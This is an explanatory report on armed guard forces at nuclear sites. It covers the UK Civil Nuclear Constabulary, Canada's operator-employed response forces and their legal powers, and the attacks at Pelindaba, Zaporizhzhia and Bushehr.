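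Steve Warren, the force's exercise and resilience manager, told the BBC that nobody had tested this scenario before. Yet real shipments had used the station, about six miles from the plant, on their way to Sellafield. The CNC had therefore passed every exercise the previous year without rehearsing an attack on one of its own routes. Its officers might still have defeated such an attack, but the public can learn little from a perfect pass rate without knowing what the exercises covered.

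The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's news page reports an "adequate" rating for the Dounreay unit's most ambitious demonstration exercise, which may be this one, though the summary gives no date. Even a good result would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because months of planning and a closed trunk road must have removed most of the surprise.

### From reactors to gas terminals

Until 2023 the law largely confined the CNC to nuclear work. The UK government's consultation paper *Civil Nuclear Constabulary* (2021) proposed a wider role for the force to make the best use of the country's protective resources. The consultation received 51 responses, including 30 from individuals and nine from policing organizations, according to the UK government's *Civil Nuclear Constabulary service expansion and diversification*.

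The Nuclear Industry Association, the trade body for the operators and their suppliers, told the government it was broadly in favour (NIA, 2021). Nuclear Free Local Authorities, a group of councils opposed to nuclear power, objected together with six campaign groups. It wanted the CNC's powers "limited to civil nuclear sites, as its title implies", and warned that expanding the nuclear force would come at the expense of ordinary police, according to The Ferret's *UK government plan to give armed police more powers*.

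The Energy Act 2023 amended the 2004 Act to allow the wider role. On April 1, 2025 the CNC took over armed protection at four energy sites: St Fergus and Garlogie in Scotland, and Easington and Bacton in England. More than 100 officers transferred from the Ministry of Defence Police, which had guarded these sites.

The CNC has a more limited task at the four new sites than at a nuclear site, where it must defend the nuclear material, deny attackers access to it and recover it if they seize it. Its officers at the new sites detect and deter attackers and respond in support of the local police. A successful attack on a gas terminal could kill people and cut off supplies, but it wouldn't release radiation or give anybody the material for a bomb.

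The strongest reason for the change is that Britain's old reactors are closing before all the new ones are ready. A force that shrank with every closure could be short of officers when Hinkley Point C, now under construction, needs them, because firearms officers take a long time to recruit, vet and train. Guarding gas terminals keeps experienced officers employed in the meantime and spreads the cost of the headquarters and training centres among more customers.

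The campaigners' concern that the force would keep growing was reasonable. The CNC is already authorized to protect cross-Channel ferries, and it describes its expansion the way a business looking for clients would. But there is little sign so far that the nuclear sites have lost officers as a result, because the four energy sites came with their own staff and separate funding. The expansion could still harm the nuclear sites indirectly, for example if the new officers competed for places at training centres that are already short of space.

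### On call for the rest of the country

CNC officers also belong to the Strategic Armed Policing Reserve, which sends armed police to other forces when they need help. The CNC supplies more than 60 percent of the country's armed surge capability. In 2025/26 it helped protect visits by the presidents of France and the United States.

In a normal year this should have little effect on the nuclear sites. The CNC delivered just over 150 shifts for the national surge role in 2025/26. If 1,400 officers each worked 200 shifts, the force would work 280,000, so surge duty took about one shift in 1,900. State visits would add to this, but even several times as many shifts would be a small share of the total. Officers who spend years guarding quiet sites may also gain useful experience from such work.

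A more serious test would be several terrorist attacks within a few days, when the government would want armed police in city centres just as it had most reason to worry about nuclear sites. The force supplies over half of the surge, so it could hardly refuse to send anyone. Belgium faced a milder version of this choice in 2023, when it moved police from Doel to the port of Antwerp.

British security plans offer some protection against this because each site has to keep the cover that the regulator approved, so the officers sent elsewhere should be those who are off duty or above the minimum. That works for a weekend, but if the emergency lasted for weeks, tired officers would have to cover extra shifts, or the government would have to find replacements who didn't know the sites. The force could make its readiness figures more informative by reporting whether shortfalls became more common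 while its officers were away.

### Which shipments need an armed escort?

CNC officers accompany nuclear material by road, rail and sea. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's *CNC officers praised after safely escorting MOX shipment to Japan* describes how the force recently guarded another cargo of plutonium fuel from France to Japan, with officers aboard two ships for the whole voyage. The dispute in 2026 was about less dangerous shipments.

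The plan to reduce armed escorts began with a government review of nuclear regulation, which ministers answered in March in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). Nuclear Transport Solutions, the part of the NDA group that moves nuclear material, proposed ending mandatory CNC escorts "where they do not provide a proportionate security benefit". The *Whitehaven News* reported the plan on October 7, two weeks after the Dounreay exercise, and nuclear-news reposted the article as *Plans to reduce armed Civil Nuclear Constabulary escorts* (2026).

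The NDA group said some rules still required armed escorts for lower-risk routes and materials. Under its proposal, the company would choose suitable measures for each shipment while meeting the regulator's requirements. The company estimated that better-matched security could cut costs by 10 to 20 percent and shorten shipment planning by four to eight weeks.

Matt Okuhara, who served in the CNC from 2006 to 2012, called it a bad idea. He argued that the material needed a strong deterrent force during transport because anyone who got hold of it could use it in a dirty bomb or as a poison.

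Okuhara is right that material is exposed in transit. A lorry on a public road has no perimeter fence, vital area or hardened alarm station, so the container is the main thing that delays attackers. If armed officers are not already with the lorry, the nearest may be half an hour away, and possibly further in Caithness.

But he treats all radioactive cargo alike, while the IAEA distinguishes between types. A flask of spent fuel from a British power station weighs about 50 tonnes, so thieves would need heavy lifting equipment to take it, or a way to open it without receiving a fatal dose of radiation. Some waste would be of little use to a bomb-maker. Sending armed police with every such load uses officers who could be guarding plutonium.

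On balance, the proposal is sound in principle, provided the company does not have the final word on which shipments are low-risk. It would gain from every escort it dropped, while the public would bear most of the harm from a mistake. ONR could publish general criteria for dropping an escort without revealing any route. It could also require an exercise to test how quickly the nearest armed police could respond to an attack on an unescorted load.

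### The force's own secrets

Anyone planning an attack would benefit from knowing the CNC's rosters, radio procedures or officers' home addresses. The Authority recorded 26 security breaches and incidents in 2025/26, down from 35 the year before.

| Type of incident | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise of personal data | 14 | 17 |
| Loss or theft of classified devices or papers outside secured premises | 3 | 2 |
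| Loss of devices, papers or other assets from secured premises | 0 | 3 |
| Insecure disposal | 1 | 0 |
| Other "low level" incidents | 17 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 26 |

The fall came entirely from the "low level" group. All the other types together rose from 18 to 22, and the three losses from secured premises were the first in at least five years. These numbers are small enough to change by chance, and a careful force can record more incidents because its staff report mistakes honestly. Still, the figures are not evidence that the force's information became safer.

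The Authority reported two of the personal data breaches to the national data protection regulator. The regulator closed one, which involved employees' payslips, without further action, and the other was still under investigation. Payslips can show who works for an armed nuclear force. The people who filmed the Belgian nuclear official at home needed that kind of information to choose their target.

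The nuclear regulator, ONR, inspected how the CNC's leaders managed cyber security and sent the Authority an enforcement letter with one formal issue and six observations, mostly about oversight, reporting and risk management. The Authority said the findings had less to do with its technical defences. It submitted an improvement plan by the deadline of January 31, 2026, but ONR asked for more detail and more risk analysis.

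ONR then paused the timetable and began advising the Authority on a new plan, at the Authority's expense. The Authority also budgeted 300,000 pounds for three cyber security specialists in 2026/27, about 0.15 percent of its running costs for the year.

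## Canada: armed guards employed by the operator

The organizations that run Canada's nuclear power plants employ and train the armed guards who would respond first to an attack. The federal regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), decides which attackers the guards must be able to stop, and outside police act as reinforcements.

### From outside police to a force on site

Until autumn 2001, Canadian plants relied on outside police for an armed response. In October, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, the CNSC sent an emergency order to the operators of power plants and major nuclear research sites. According to the Canada Gazette (2005), the federal government's official journal, this order and a second one for lower-risk sites required, among other things, immediate armed response on site at certain facilities, closer screening of staff and contractors, and more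 searches of people and vehicles.

Recruiting, vetting and training an armed team takes much longer than a few weeks, so regional police provided the armed response at the Ontario plants until the operators had their own teams.

The CNSC then moved the emergency requirements into permanent regulations. According to the CNSC's *Backgrounder on Amendments to the Nuclear Security Regulations*, it wanted an armed force that was always available and could intervene immediately. From November 2006, section 32 of the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2006) required operators to maintain, at all times, an on-site nuclear response force capable of an "effective intervention" against the design basis threat and any other credible threat.

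This duty applies at what Canadian law calls high-security sites, which hold Category I or II material. Canada has 13 of them, run by five licence holders. Power plants are included because their spent fuel contains plutonium.

### Two sets of rules in 2026

The Canada Gazette's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025) replaced the old regulations on October 30, 2025, but sites already licensed on that day stay under the old rules for two more years. The big Ontario plants therefore remain under the 2006 requirement until October 2027, while applicants for new sites must follow the new regulations now. Parliament has also passed a third set of rules, as amendments to the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (1997), but these were not yet in force in the version of the Act current to April 28, 2026.

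| | 2006 rule | 2025 regulations | Amendments passed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies to existing sites until October 2027 | Apply to new applicants now | Not in force in April 2026 |
| Armed force on site | Required at all times | Required, with an exception | Required at all times, with exceptions |
| What it must be able to do | Make an effective intervention | Make one in combination with outside forces and other security measures | Left mostly to regulations |
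| How an operator can do without it | No exception in section 32 | Give 90 days' notice and evidence that other measures suffice | Get the CNSC's approval for police, soldiers or other measures |

The old rule required the force on site to be capable of an effective intervention. The 2025 regulations let the operator count walls, alarms and outside police towards the same result, so the force can be smaller. They also let an operator have no armed force on site if it shows that its other measures would stop the attackers in the design basis threat.

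The new definition of an outside force also adds military units and any other group capable of an effective intervention to the local, provincial and federal police in the old one. The last category seems to allow a company team that covers several small reactors from one base.

The regulator wanted this flexibility mainly for small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts each. A government-backed committee had complained that the old rules would require these reactors to have security comparable to a full-scale plant's. Designers could instead put vital equipment underground or behind walls that take hours to breach.

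That is reasonable if the barriers hold until help arrives. But the CNSC gives the design basis threat only to licensees of high-security sites. Industry representatives asked it to share the threat with reactor vendors and licence applicants, who otherwise have to design walls without knowing what explosives the attackers are assumed to have. The CNSC said it would consider this in a separate review of the threat.

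The exception in the 2025 regulations also does not require an operator to wait for the CNSC's approval before it starts operating without an armed force. The operator must send its evidence at least 90 days beforehand, and the CNSC can still inspect the site and take enforcement action if it finds the evidence weak. The 2023 amendments would require approval first, which is safer because a plant can't quickly rebuild a trained team that it has disbanded.

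### Who can join

Canadian regulations call the operator's guards *nuclear security officers*. Those with firearms training can also belong to the on-site response force. The operator may instead retain police or soldiers for the force, as long as they are permanently stationed at the site.

Under the 2025 regulations, a nuclear security officer must be a Canadian citizen or permanent resident. Before they start work, a doctor must certify that no medical condition would prevent them from doing the job, a fitness consultant must certify that they are physically able to do it, and a psychologist must certify that they are psychologically able to do it. The operator must train and test officers in first aid, the use of force, the site's security procedures and the threats it faces.

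The guards also need an enhanced security clearance. The operator considers an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, a credit check, and any links to terrorism or organized crime. It must also consider whether someone could pressure the candidate into helping an attacker. It can skip this review if the candidate already holds a suitable clearance from another operator or from the government.

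Both the clearance and the permission to work as an officer last up to five years. This is a long time for someone with a gun and access to the plant, since debts or new friends can change a person's loyalties much sooner. France now repeats its checks every year. Canadian operators must train supervisors to notice and report worrying behaviour, which helps but depends on people being willing to report a colleague.

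The regulations don't specify weapons, marksmanship scores or team size. A CNSC document, REGDOC-2.12.1, contains more detailed requirements, and its first volume covers how operators establish, equip, train, test and deploy a response force. The CNSC's *Document History of REGDOC-2.12.1, High-Security Sites* (2018) shows that the current version dates from September 2018 and that only people with a valid need to know can read it. The CNSC plans to revise its supporting documents to match the new regulations.

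### Outside police and regular exercises

Operators that employ armed guards still need police support. Each operator must have a signed agreement with an outside response force covering when and how to call for help, who does what, and how the two sides will communicate. The outside force must visit the plant every year and help write the contingency plan. For a high-security site, the operator also has to analyse the routes attackers might take, how long each barrier would delay them, and how quickly responders would arrive.

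An annual visit is a modest requirement. Police who had joined since the last visit would need the operator's guards to lead them to the right building, so the agreement is most useful where an armed force is still on site to meet them.

The 2025 regulations require operators to hold a security drill at least every 30 days, and each officer with duties under the contingency plan must take part in one every quarter. A drill only has to test staff readiness and one security measure or one part of the plan. At least every two years, the operator and the outside force must also hold a full exercise that tests whether they could stop the attackers in the design basis threat.

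One full exercise every two years at each of Canada's 13 high-security sites works out to six or seven a year across the country. The two-year interval is more specific than the IAEA's advice on sabotage, but less frequent than its minimum of one exercise a year for sites with Category I material. Monthly drills would make up for this only if some of them included a realistic mock attack.

The regulations don't use the term "force-on-force" or specify how many mock attackers must take part. The operator runs the exercise, notifies the CNSC at least four months ahead, and afterwards sends it the scenario, an evaluation of both forces and a list of problems to fix. The CNSC also checks police arrangements through inspections and what it calls performance testing exercises.

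As in Britain, the people being tested have a say in the scenario. The CNSC can discourage easy scenarios by reviewing them and running its own tests. The regulations require operators to send their results to the regulator but not to publish them. Even a yearly count of exercises and serious weaknesses found, without naming the sites, would show the public whether the exercises were revealing weaknesses.

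### How a company's employee can carry a gun

Canadian law tightly restricts handguns and other weapons that a response force might use. The Criminal Code exempts "public officers" on duty from many of these rules. The Government of Canada's *Regulations Prescribing Public Officers* (1998) extend that status to certain employees of federal, provincial or municipal governments, so a power company's guard doesn't clearly qualify. The government proposed a special amendment even for guards at the Bank of Canada and the Royal Canadian Mint, a Justice Department lawyer told MPs, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

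Nuclear guards are instead armed under section 117.08 of the Criminal Code, which exempts people who possess weapons on behalf of, and under the authority of, a police force or a government department. Federal firearms regulations include such people among "public agents". Under REGDOC-2.12.1, the operator asks the CNSC to designate each member of its response force as a "CNSC-sponsored public agent". This designation allows the member to have firearms and prohibited weapons for duties at the site.

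The company pays and schedules the guards, but they carry weapons under the authority of the agency that regulates the company. A CNSC discussion paper, *DIS-24-04, Future Amendments the Nuclear Security Regulations* (2024), dealt with transferring ownership of the firearms to the operators, which implies that the operators did not own them at the time.

The 2023 amendments would let the CNSC directly authorize an operator to acquire and possess firearms, prohibited weapons and prohibited devices despite the usual restrictions. The operator could transfer them only to a public agency or another authorized operator, and would have to report on them to the federal Registrar of Firearms.

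### What Ontario's law adds

Permission to carry a gun does not give a guard the power to search or arrest anyone. In Ontario, provincial law supplies those powers.

For decades Ontario relied on its *Public Works Protection Act* (Government of Ontario, 1990), which let the head of a body that owned a public work appoint guards with the powers of peace officers. Global News' *4 years after Toronto G20 Ontario replaces secret law* traced the law to fears of Nazi saboteurs. The law became notorious after the province quietly made a regulation under it to expand police powers for the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto. Ontario's ombudsman called the regulation "likely illegal".

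The province replaced it with the Government of Ontario's *Security for Courts, Electricity Generating Facilities and Nuclear Facilities Act, 2014* (2014). Guards appointed under the new law are peace officers while they provide security at a listed site. They can:

- demand identification and ask questions to assess whether someone is a risk;
- search people, vehicles and belongings without a warrant;
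- refuse entry or order someone to leave, and use reasonable force if the person does not comply;
- arrest people who break these rules, then promptly hand them over to the police.

The maximum penalty under this law is a $2,000 fine and 60 days in prison. This is appropriate for trespassing, but an armed attacker would face much more serious charges under the Criminal Code.

Ontario's *O. Reg. 112/15* (2015) applies the law to both Bruce plants, the Darlington and Pickering plants, and the Chalk River research laboratories. It lets Ontario Power Generation (OPG), the provincially owned utility, appoint its own nuclear security officers at Darlington and Pickering and at the waste sites there. Bruce Power, which runs the Bruce plants, is a private company, so "operator's guards" can mean employees of a public or private body.

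A CNSC official told MPs that nuclear security officers had peace officer status in only some provinces, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The 2023 amendments would let the CNSC designate them as peace officers throughout Canada, which provincial law can't do. Their powers would be limited to checking identity, searching, seizing dangerous items or evidence, and arresting people for certain offences, and would apply only at their own site.

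### When a guard may shoot

Section 25 of the Criminal Code lets people enforcing the law use necessary force if they act on reasonable grounds. But they may use force likely to kill only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to save themselves, or someone under their protection, from death or grievous bodily harm.

Peace officers may also use deadly force against a suspect fleeing a lawful arrest if they reasonably believe it is necessary to protect anyone from imminent or future death or grievous bodily harm, and if no less violent means would prevent the escape. The 2023 amendments would apply these rules to federally designated guards.

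If a thief were running from a site with stolen plutonium and no longer threatening anyone there, an ordinary private guard would have trouble claiming that shooting the thief was necessary to save a person under the guard's protection. A peace officer could argue that the shooting protected people the plutonium might later kill, though a court would still ask whether a locked gate or a police roadblock could have stopped the thief.

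A saboteur at a cooling pump is a harder case because they are not running away. A guard could argue that wrecking the pump would endanger the plant's staff, whom the guard is there to protect. The guard could also rely on another section of the Code, which lets anyone use reasonable force to prevent an offence likely to cause immediate and serious injury. Both arguments are stronger if the guard knows what the pump does and whether a backup is working, so training on the reactor's safety systems has legal as well as tactical value.

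### The case for the operator's own force

Armed employees are already on site, so they can respond quickly, as French gendarmes and British nuclear police can. Like Orano's guards in France, they may also spend many years at one plant, which would make them likely to notice a new padlock or a contractor in the wrong corridor.

The clearest advantage of having the operator employ the guards is that one organization is responsible for the whole defence. A Canadian operator that neglects its fences makes its own response force's job harder, and the CNSC knows whom to hold accountable. In France, by contrast, EDF could put off improving its fences while the state supplied the gendarmes.

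The same arrangement lets the operator decide whether to spend money on physical barriers or guards. This can provide a better defence for the same price, or a cheaper one that seems as good in the plans but is weaker in practice.

### Cost pressure

The government's impact statement for the 2025 regulations shows how much money is at stake. It estimated the savings at a small reactor that used better design and outside responders to eliminate five security posts:

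| Item | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Hourly wage of a response force member | 52 |
| Yearly cost of one member, with vacation pay and overhead | 143,000 |
| Yearly cost of one post filled around the clock by five people | 715,000 |
| Yearly saving from eliminating five posts | 3,575,000 |

Lower staffing at all the small reactors the government expected by 2036 was worth 196.8 million dollars in present value, almost nine-tenths of the measured benefits of the new regulations. If Canada built few or no small reactors, the regulations would have a net cost of 101.1 million dollars, excluding the benefits of better security, which the government could not express in dollars.

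These figures show why an operator might persuade itself that its walls are strong enough. It would save 3.6 million dollars every year, and it might never face an attack that proved it wrong. The figures don't show that the CNSC weakened security to save money. The largest cost in the same estimate was 76.6 million dollars for better protection of vital areas, mostly at existing sites.

State forces also face budget pressures, as Belgium's unfilled police posts show. The best protection is a regulator that must approve cuts in advance, which is a good reason to bring the 2023 amendments into force before operators begin using the exception in the 2025 regulations.

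### Strikes

Guards employed by the operator can strike, and the plant needs protection even when its reactor is shut down. An operator that lost half its guards to a labour dispute would still have to maintain its response force. It could bring in police, but most would know the plant only from annual visits.

Public employment doesn't remove the risk of a strike either, as the Belgian police unions showed when they gave notice of one. Whoever employs the force needs an agreement on minimum staffing during a dispute, and the outside police should practise taking over. Soldiers and gendarmes are easier to keep at work, which is an advantage of the French system.

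### A company's power to use deadly force

Some people will object to any company employing guards who may kill someone to protect its plant. The company controls the guards' pay and careers, and may want to avoid embarrassment after an unjustified shooting. The usual worries about private security, such as low pay and poor training, apply less here because response force members earn about $52 an hour and face much stricter checks than ordinary security guards.

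The guards' narrow powers also help. They can't investigate crimes or patrol the nearby town as police, and they must hand over anyone they arrest. The 2023 amendments would allow only the operator's own employees to serve as nuclear security officers, so an operator couldn't give the work to the cheapest contractor.

Accountability is weaker. Ontario's 2014 law allows the province to set up a complaints process for the guards it covers, but the short regulation that followed deals with sites and appointments and appears not to create one. The federal amendments would require the CNSC to ensure that a complaints process exists. Since the CNSC also sponsors the guards' access to weapons, an independent body would be better placed to investigate a shooting.

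The public has had little influence on these rules. When the government published draft regulations in 2022, industry submitted 103 of the 107 comments. The changes to guards' powers were part of a broader gun-control bill, and an MP said in debate (openparliament.ca) that a freeze on handguns had drawn most of the attention.

In December 2023, Parliament approved a requirement for a process to handle complaints about the guards, but it had still not taken effect more than two years later. Secrecy is justified for the guards' weapons and tactics, but it is no reason to delay the complaints process. A visitor who believes a guard searched them improperly or used too much force can complain without learning anything useful to an attacker.

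## Attacks on nuclear sites in South Africa, Ukraine, Iran and the Emirates

Attacks on nuclear sites are rare, but they test response forces in ways that exercises cannot. Armed raiders broke into a South African research centre in 2007, the Russian army captured a Ukrainian power plant in 2022, and strikes from the air hit plants in Iran and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. A guard's gunfire may have driven off some of the raiders in South Africa, but armed defenders otherwise had little effect on how these attacks ended.

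### Pelindaba, November 2007

Pelindaba, half an hour's drive west of Pretoria, is South Africa's main nuclear research centre. The apartheid government built six nuclear bombs and later dismantled them, and their highly enriched uranium went into a basement vault at the site. Foreign experts put the amount at about 220 kilograms (485 pounds), according to the Center for Public Integrity, far above the threshold for the IAEA's strictest security category.

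Shortly after midnight on November 8, 2007, four armed men got through the perimeter fence, and a second group breached it about a mile away. A camera filmed the four men, but the guards who should have been watching the screens reported nothing. One of the men spent about 20 minutes at the fence, according to CBS News' *Nuke Facility Raid An Inside Job?*. The group then walked three-quarters of a mile uphill, which probably took another 15 minutes. A guard watching the screens could have given the responders about half an hour's warning.

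The men went to the emergency control centre, where staff monitor alarms and respond to emergencies. Ria Meiring had taken the shift of a supervisor who used a wheelchair. She had brought her dog and her fiancé, Anton Gerber, an off-duty firefighter who had worked at Pelindaba for 30 years. The dog's barking alerted Gerber, and the couple phoned security just as the men burst in. One man held a gun to Meiring's head while the others attacked Gerber, who fought back until one of them shot him in the chest. He survived. The men fled with a computer, which a South African official said they later left behind.

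The security office was three minutes away, but Gerber said help took 24 minutes to arrive. CBS reporters saw a phone log with the same figure. Rob Adam, chief executive of the Nuclear Energy Corporation of South Africa (Necsa), the state company that runs the site, told them it had taken "a couple of minutes" but could not give an exact number. If the log is right, the attackers had time to walk back to the fence before anyone reached the control centre.

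It is less clear why the second group left. Adam said at the time that a member of the security staff opened fire and the intruders fled, according to AFP's *Armed gangs target SAfrican nuclear facility* (2007). A private investigator later speculated that they left because the first group had contacted them. If so, the patrol may have shot at people who were already about to leave, rather than stopping a raid.

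The first group left because of a barking dog and a man who wasn't supposed to be there. The uranium was behind more fences, cameras and locks, and nobody knows how long these would have delayed the attackers. If the security plan assumed a three-minute response, they would have had to hold for 24 minutes, eight times as long as planned.

### What the inquiries found

South Africa's nuclear regulator found evidence of negligence by some of the security staff, according to Sowetan's *NO THREAT TO reactor* (2008). The regulator told Necsa to increase patrols, rotate the staff in the control room, clear vegetation that blocked the view, and review all its security arrangements. According to CBS News' *S. Africa Mum Over Nuclear Site Break-In*, Necsa suspended six security officials within a week and later fired the two camera operators.

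IAEA experts visited in January 2008 at South Africa's invitation. They found no evidence that "sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat at any time" and suggested improvements to training and equipment (IAEA 2008). They also considered a 2006 security upgrade plan an "appropriate basis" for protecting the site. This was little reassurance, because Necsa had been carrying out that plan for more than a year when the raiders got in. The South African government also had to clear the statement before the IAEA could publish it.

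The finding about sensitive areas may be literally correct, since nobody is known to have approached the vault, but it does not show whether the guards could have stopped the four men if they had tried to reach it. The camera operators missed the intruders and the responders were probably very late, and both failures would have mattered just as much if the men had gone for the uranium.

Adam also commissioned a former employee of Kroll, an investigations company, to look into the raid. His 98-page report, finished in March 2009, has never been released in South Africa, but several people familiar with it described it to reporters for the Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba*. The investigator concluded that the raiders had planned carefully, had special training and inside help, and were probably after the uranium. The police never questioned the two suspects he identified,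 and they waited ten months to interview Gerber. They arrested only one person, a man with a SIM card from a phone stolen in the raid, but decided he had found it outside the fence. The authorities deported him.

The United States paid 8 million dollars towards better security, after threatening to withhold fuel for Pelindaba's research reactor. Necsa said it spent another 1.4 million on a new perimeter fence and on strengthening the emergency centre. But more than seven years after the raid, two people familiar with the arrangements told the Center for Public Integrity that the vault building still had no full-time guard force of its own. A guard also twice waved one of the Center's reporters through an entrance where the fingerprint scanner wasn't working.

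The worst failures in 2007 were human. Better fences and a stronger control centre are useful, but the regulator's order to rotate the control-room staff addressed those failures more directly, because people who watch an empty fence for months stop expecting to see anyone there. Unannounced tests would also help. A supervisor could send someone to the fence and time how long a patrol took to arrive, for far less than 8 million dollars.

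South Africa still held highly enriched uranium in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). In a reply published by the People's Assembly, a South African site that tracks parliament, the government said the IAEA monitors the material remotely around the clock. This should reveal a theft quickly, but the responders needed to stop it would still have to come from Pelindaba or nearby.

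### What did the raiders want?

South African officials called the raid a burglary. Adam described it to CBS as "random criminality" by one technically skilled man and some friends, and argued that sophisticated terrorists would have killed Gerber. But in the week after the raid, he had said that the two break-ins must have been coordinated, though he had no evidence yet. Necsa's general manager later said the company did not think the break-ins were related.

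Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher, thought it absurd that ordinary thieves would breach a high-voltage fence to steal office equipment. He considered the uranium the obvious target unless someone showed otherwise. The raid on the emergency centre fits this theory reasonably well, since seizing the centre first could have delayed the alarm while others went to the vault. The main evidence against the theory is that the raiders never went near the uranium.

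A third explanation comes from a secret South African intelligence briefing of 2009, leaked to Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* (2015). The briefing records a suspicion that the thefts and break-ins were meant to help China develop a rival to a new type of reactor that South Africa was working on, which would explain the intruders' interest in a computer. But the passages that Al Jazeera published contain no proof, and a shooting would be unusual in industrial espionage.

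Inside help looks likely under any of these theories, because the men knew the site's security so well. Their aim is still disputed, which matters because a state's design basis threat depends partly on what it thinks attackers have already tried. Two teams attacked Pelindaba, but a government that records the attack as a burglary has less reason to prepare for two trained teams.

### Zaporizhzhia, March 2022

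Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, is Europe's largest nuclear power plant, with six reactors. Its defenders included members of Ukraine's National Guard, a military force, and were much better armed than the guards at Pelindaba. They also expected an attack. A few hours before the attack, the plant had announced that its assigned unit was ready for combat.

NPR's *Video analysis reveals Russian attack on Ukrainian nuclear plant veered near disaster* (2022) reconstructed the battle, largely from more than four hours of security camera footage:

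- Just before 11:30 p.m. on March 3, two tanks and about ten armoured vehicles began a slow approach along the main service road.
- About an hour and 20 minutes later, a Ukrainian missile disabled one of the tanks, and the Russians returned fire.
- By 2:25 a.m. the fighting was largely over. Russian reinforcements then arrived.
- At about 2:50 a.m. fire engines reached the plant, where a training building was burning. Russian troops apparently made them turn back.

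The night attack on the Zaporizhzhia plant killed three Ukrainian servicemen and wounded two, according to the plant's operator, Energoatom (Interfax-Ukraine, *Three Ukrainian servicemen killed, two wounded in night attack on Zaporizhia NPP*, 2022). No plant employees were hurt. The fire burned until 6:20 a.m. (Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine, *Zaporizhzhya NPP*, 2022).

### Why a plant's defenders cannot hold off an army

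The first reason is the size of the attacking force. If each armoured vehicle carried a typical load of seven or eight soldiers, about 75 came in the first column. By the earlier estimate, an average French platoon has about ten gendarmes on duty. Even five times as many could not counter a tank, which can fire on a building from well beyond the range of a gendarme's rifle.

A response force also relies on help from outside, so extra soldiers and missiles would not solve the problem. French gendarmes, for example, need to hold out only until the GIGN arrives. In an invasion, the attackers may control the roads, and the defenders' army may be fighting elsewhere. A long fight usually helps the defenders against terrorists, who have only the people and ammunition they brought, but it helps an invading army, which can keep sending more of both.

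The usual tactic of gathering around the vital points may also make matters worse. It makes sense against saboteurs who want to destroy a pump, but Russia wanted to capture the plant, which soldiers can do without going near the pumps. Defending the pump room to the end would have drawn heavy weapons fire onto the equipment that the defenders most needed to keep intact.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, at first said that a single projectile had hit the training building and that the safety systems were unaffected, but NPR found that Russian troops had fired repeatedly towards the reactor buildings. The footage supported the Ukrainian regulator's reports of damage to the Unit 1 reactor building, the Unit 6 transformer and an area for storing spent fuel. The fighting also damaged two of the plant's four high-voltage lines, and what may have been a shell landed less than 250 feet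 from the Unit 2 reactor building.

Still, no radiation escaped, and the thick containment around the reactors would have withstood much more. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, was more worried about the power and cooling systems outside it. He said the fuel could have begun to suffer damage within a couple of hours if the battle had disabled enough of these systems and engineers had been unable to reach the backups. Tom Bielefeld, a nuclear security analyst, called the possible shell near Unit 2 a "near miss" because it landed beside a less protected building for handling radioactive waste.

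Plant staff prevented the most dangerous consequences. Oleg Dudar, who headed the operational unit, said his staff carried out complex switching operations under direct fire. Energoatom had also shut down two of the six reactors after the invasion began on February 24. A reactor's fuel produces less heat with each day after shutdown, which gives engineers more time to restore cooling if it fails. An operator with a few days' warning can therefore make an attack less dangerous by shutting down reactors, even if guards can't defend the plant against tanks.

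The guards may still have been right to stay. They forced the attackers to fight for the site and destroyed a tank, and a state may have good reasons not to surrender its largest power station. But it is safer to stop an armoured column many kilometres away, where missed shots will not hit the plant.

Article 56 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power plants special protection from attack. It also permits installations whose only purpose is to defend the plants, provided their weapons are limited to that task. A response force fits this description better than an artillery battery would.

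### Who has guarded Zaporizhzhia since

Russian troops have controlled the site since the battle. A 2024 IAEA report described armed troops there, who Russia says belong to its National Guard, and anti-personnel mines between the inner and outer fences, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA reports presence of Russian armed troops, military equipment*. Russia's defence ministry, National Guard and interior ministry provided security when IAEA observers changed over in April 2026, according to Interfax's *IAEA rotates its Zaporozhye NPP mission* (2026).

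The plant therefore has many armed guards, but the IAEA's member states consider their presence illegitimate. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) repeats the member states' calls for all unauthorized military personnel to leave and for the plant to return to Ukrainian control. Ukraine's interior ministry accuses Russia of using the site as a base from which to shell towns across the reservoir. Ukraine is a party to the war, but IAEA staff at the plant have also reported Russian military equipment there and gunfire inside the perimeter.

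These troops could probably stop a small group of raiders, but they have been much less useful against the plant's biggest problem, losing the outside electricity that runs its cooling and other safety systems. The IAEA counted nine complete losses between the start of the war and July 4, 2025. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour 2026) reports three more in the first eight days of August 2026. By November 2026 the total had passed two dozen. Each time, emergency diesel generators had to take over.

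On May 30, 2026, a drone made a hole in the wall of the Unit 6 turbine hall. Grossi said this was the first time since April 2024 that military activity had directly affected the site, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine’s nuclear sites* (2026). The IAEA did not say who launched the drone.

### Bushehr and Barakah, 2026

Iran's operating nuclear power plant, Bushehr, is on the Persian Gulf coast. On March 17, 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on the country, a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor. Another strike on April 4 killed a member of the plant's security staff, according to Roxey and Sokolski (2026), in *Congress must demand that Washington reduce military vulnerabilities*, an opinion article first published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

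A guard with a rifle could not have stopped either projectile. The death shows that guards also need protection from air attack. They work outdoors, near fences and gates, and a plant that loses them to one strike is easier to enter afterwards. In wartime, shelters and spare staff may help a guard force more than better weapons would. The IAEA carried out a routine inspection at Bushehr around the start of June, after stopping all its field inspections in Iran in February.

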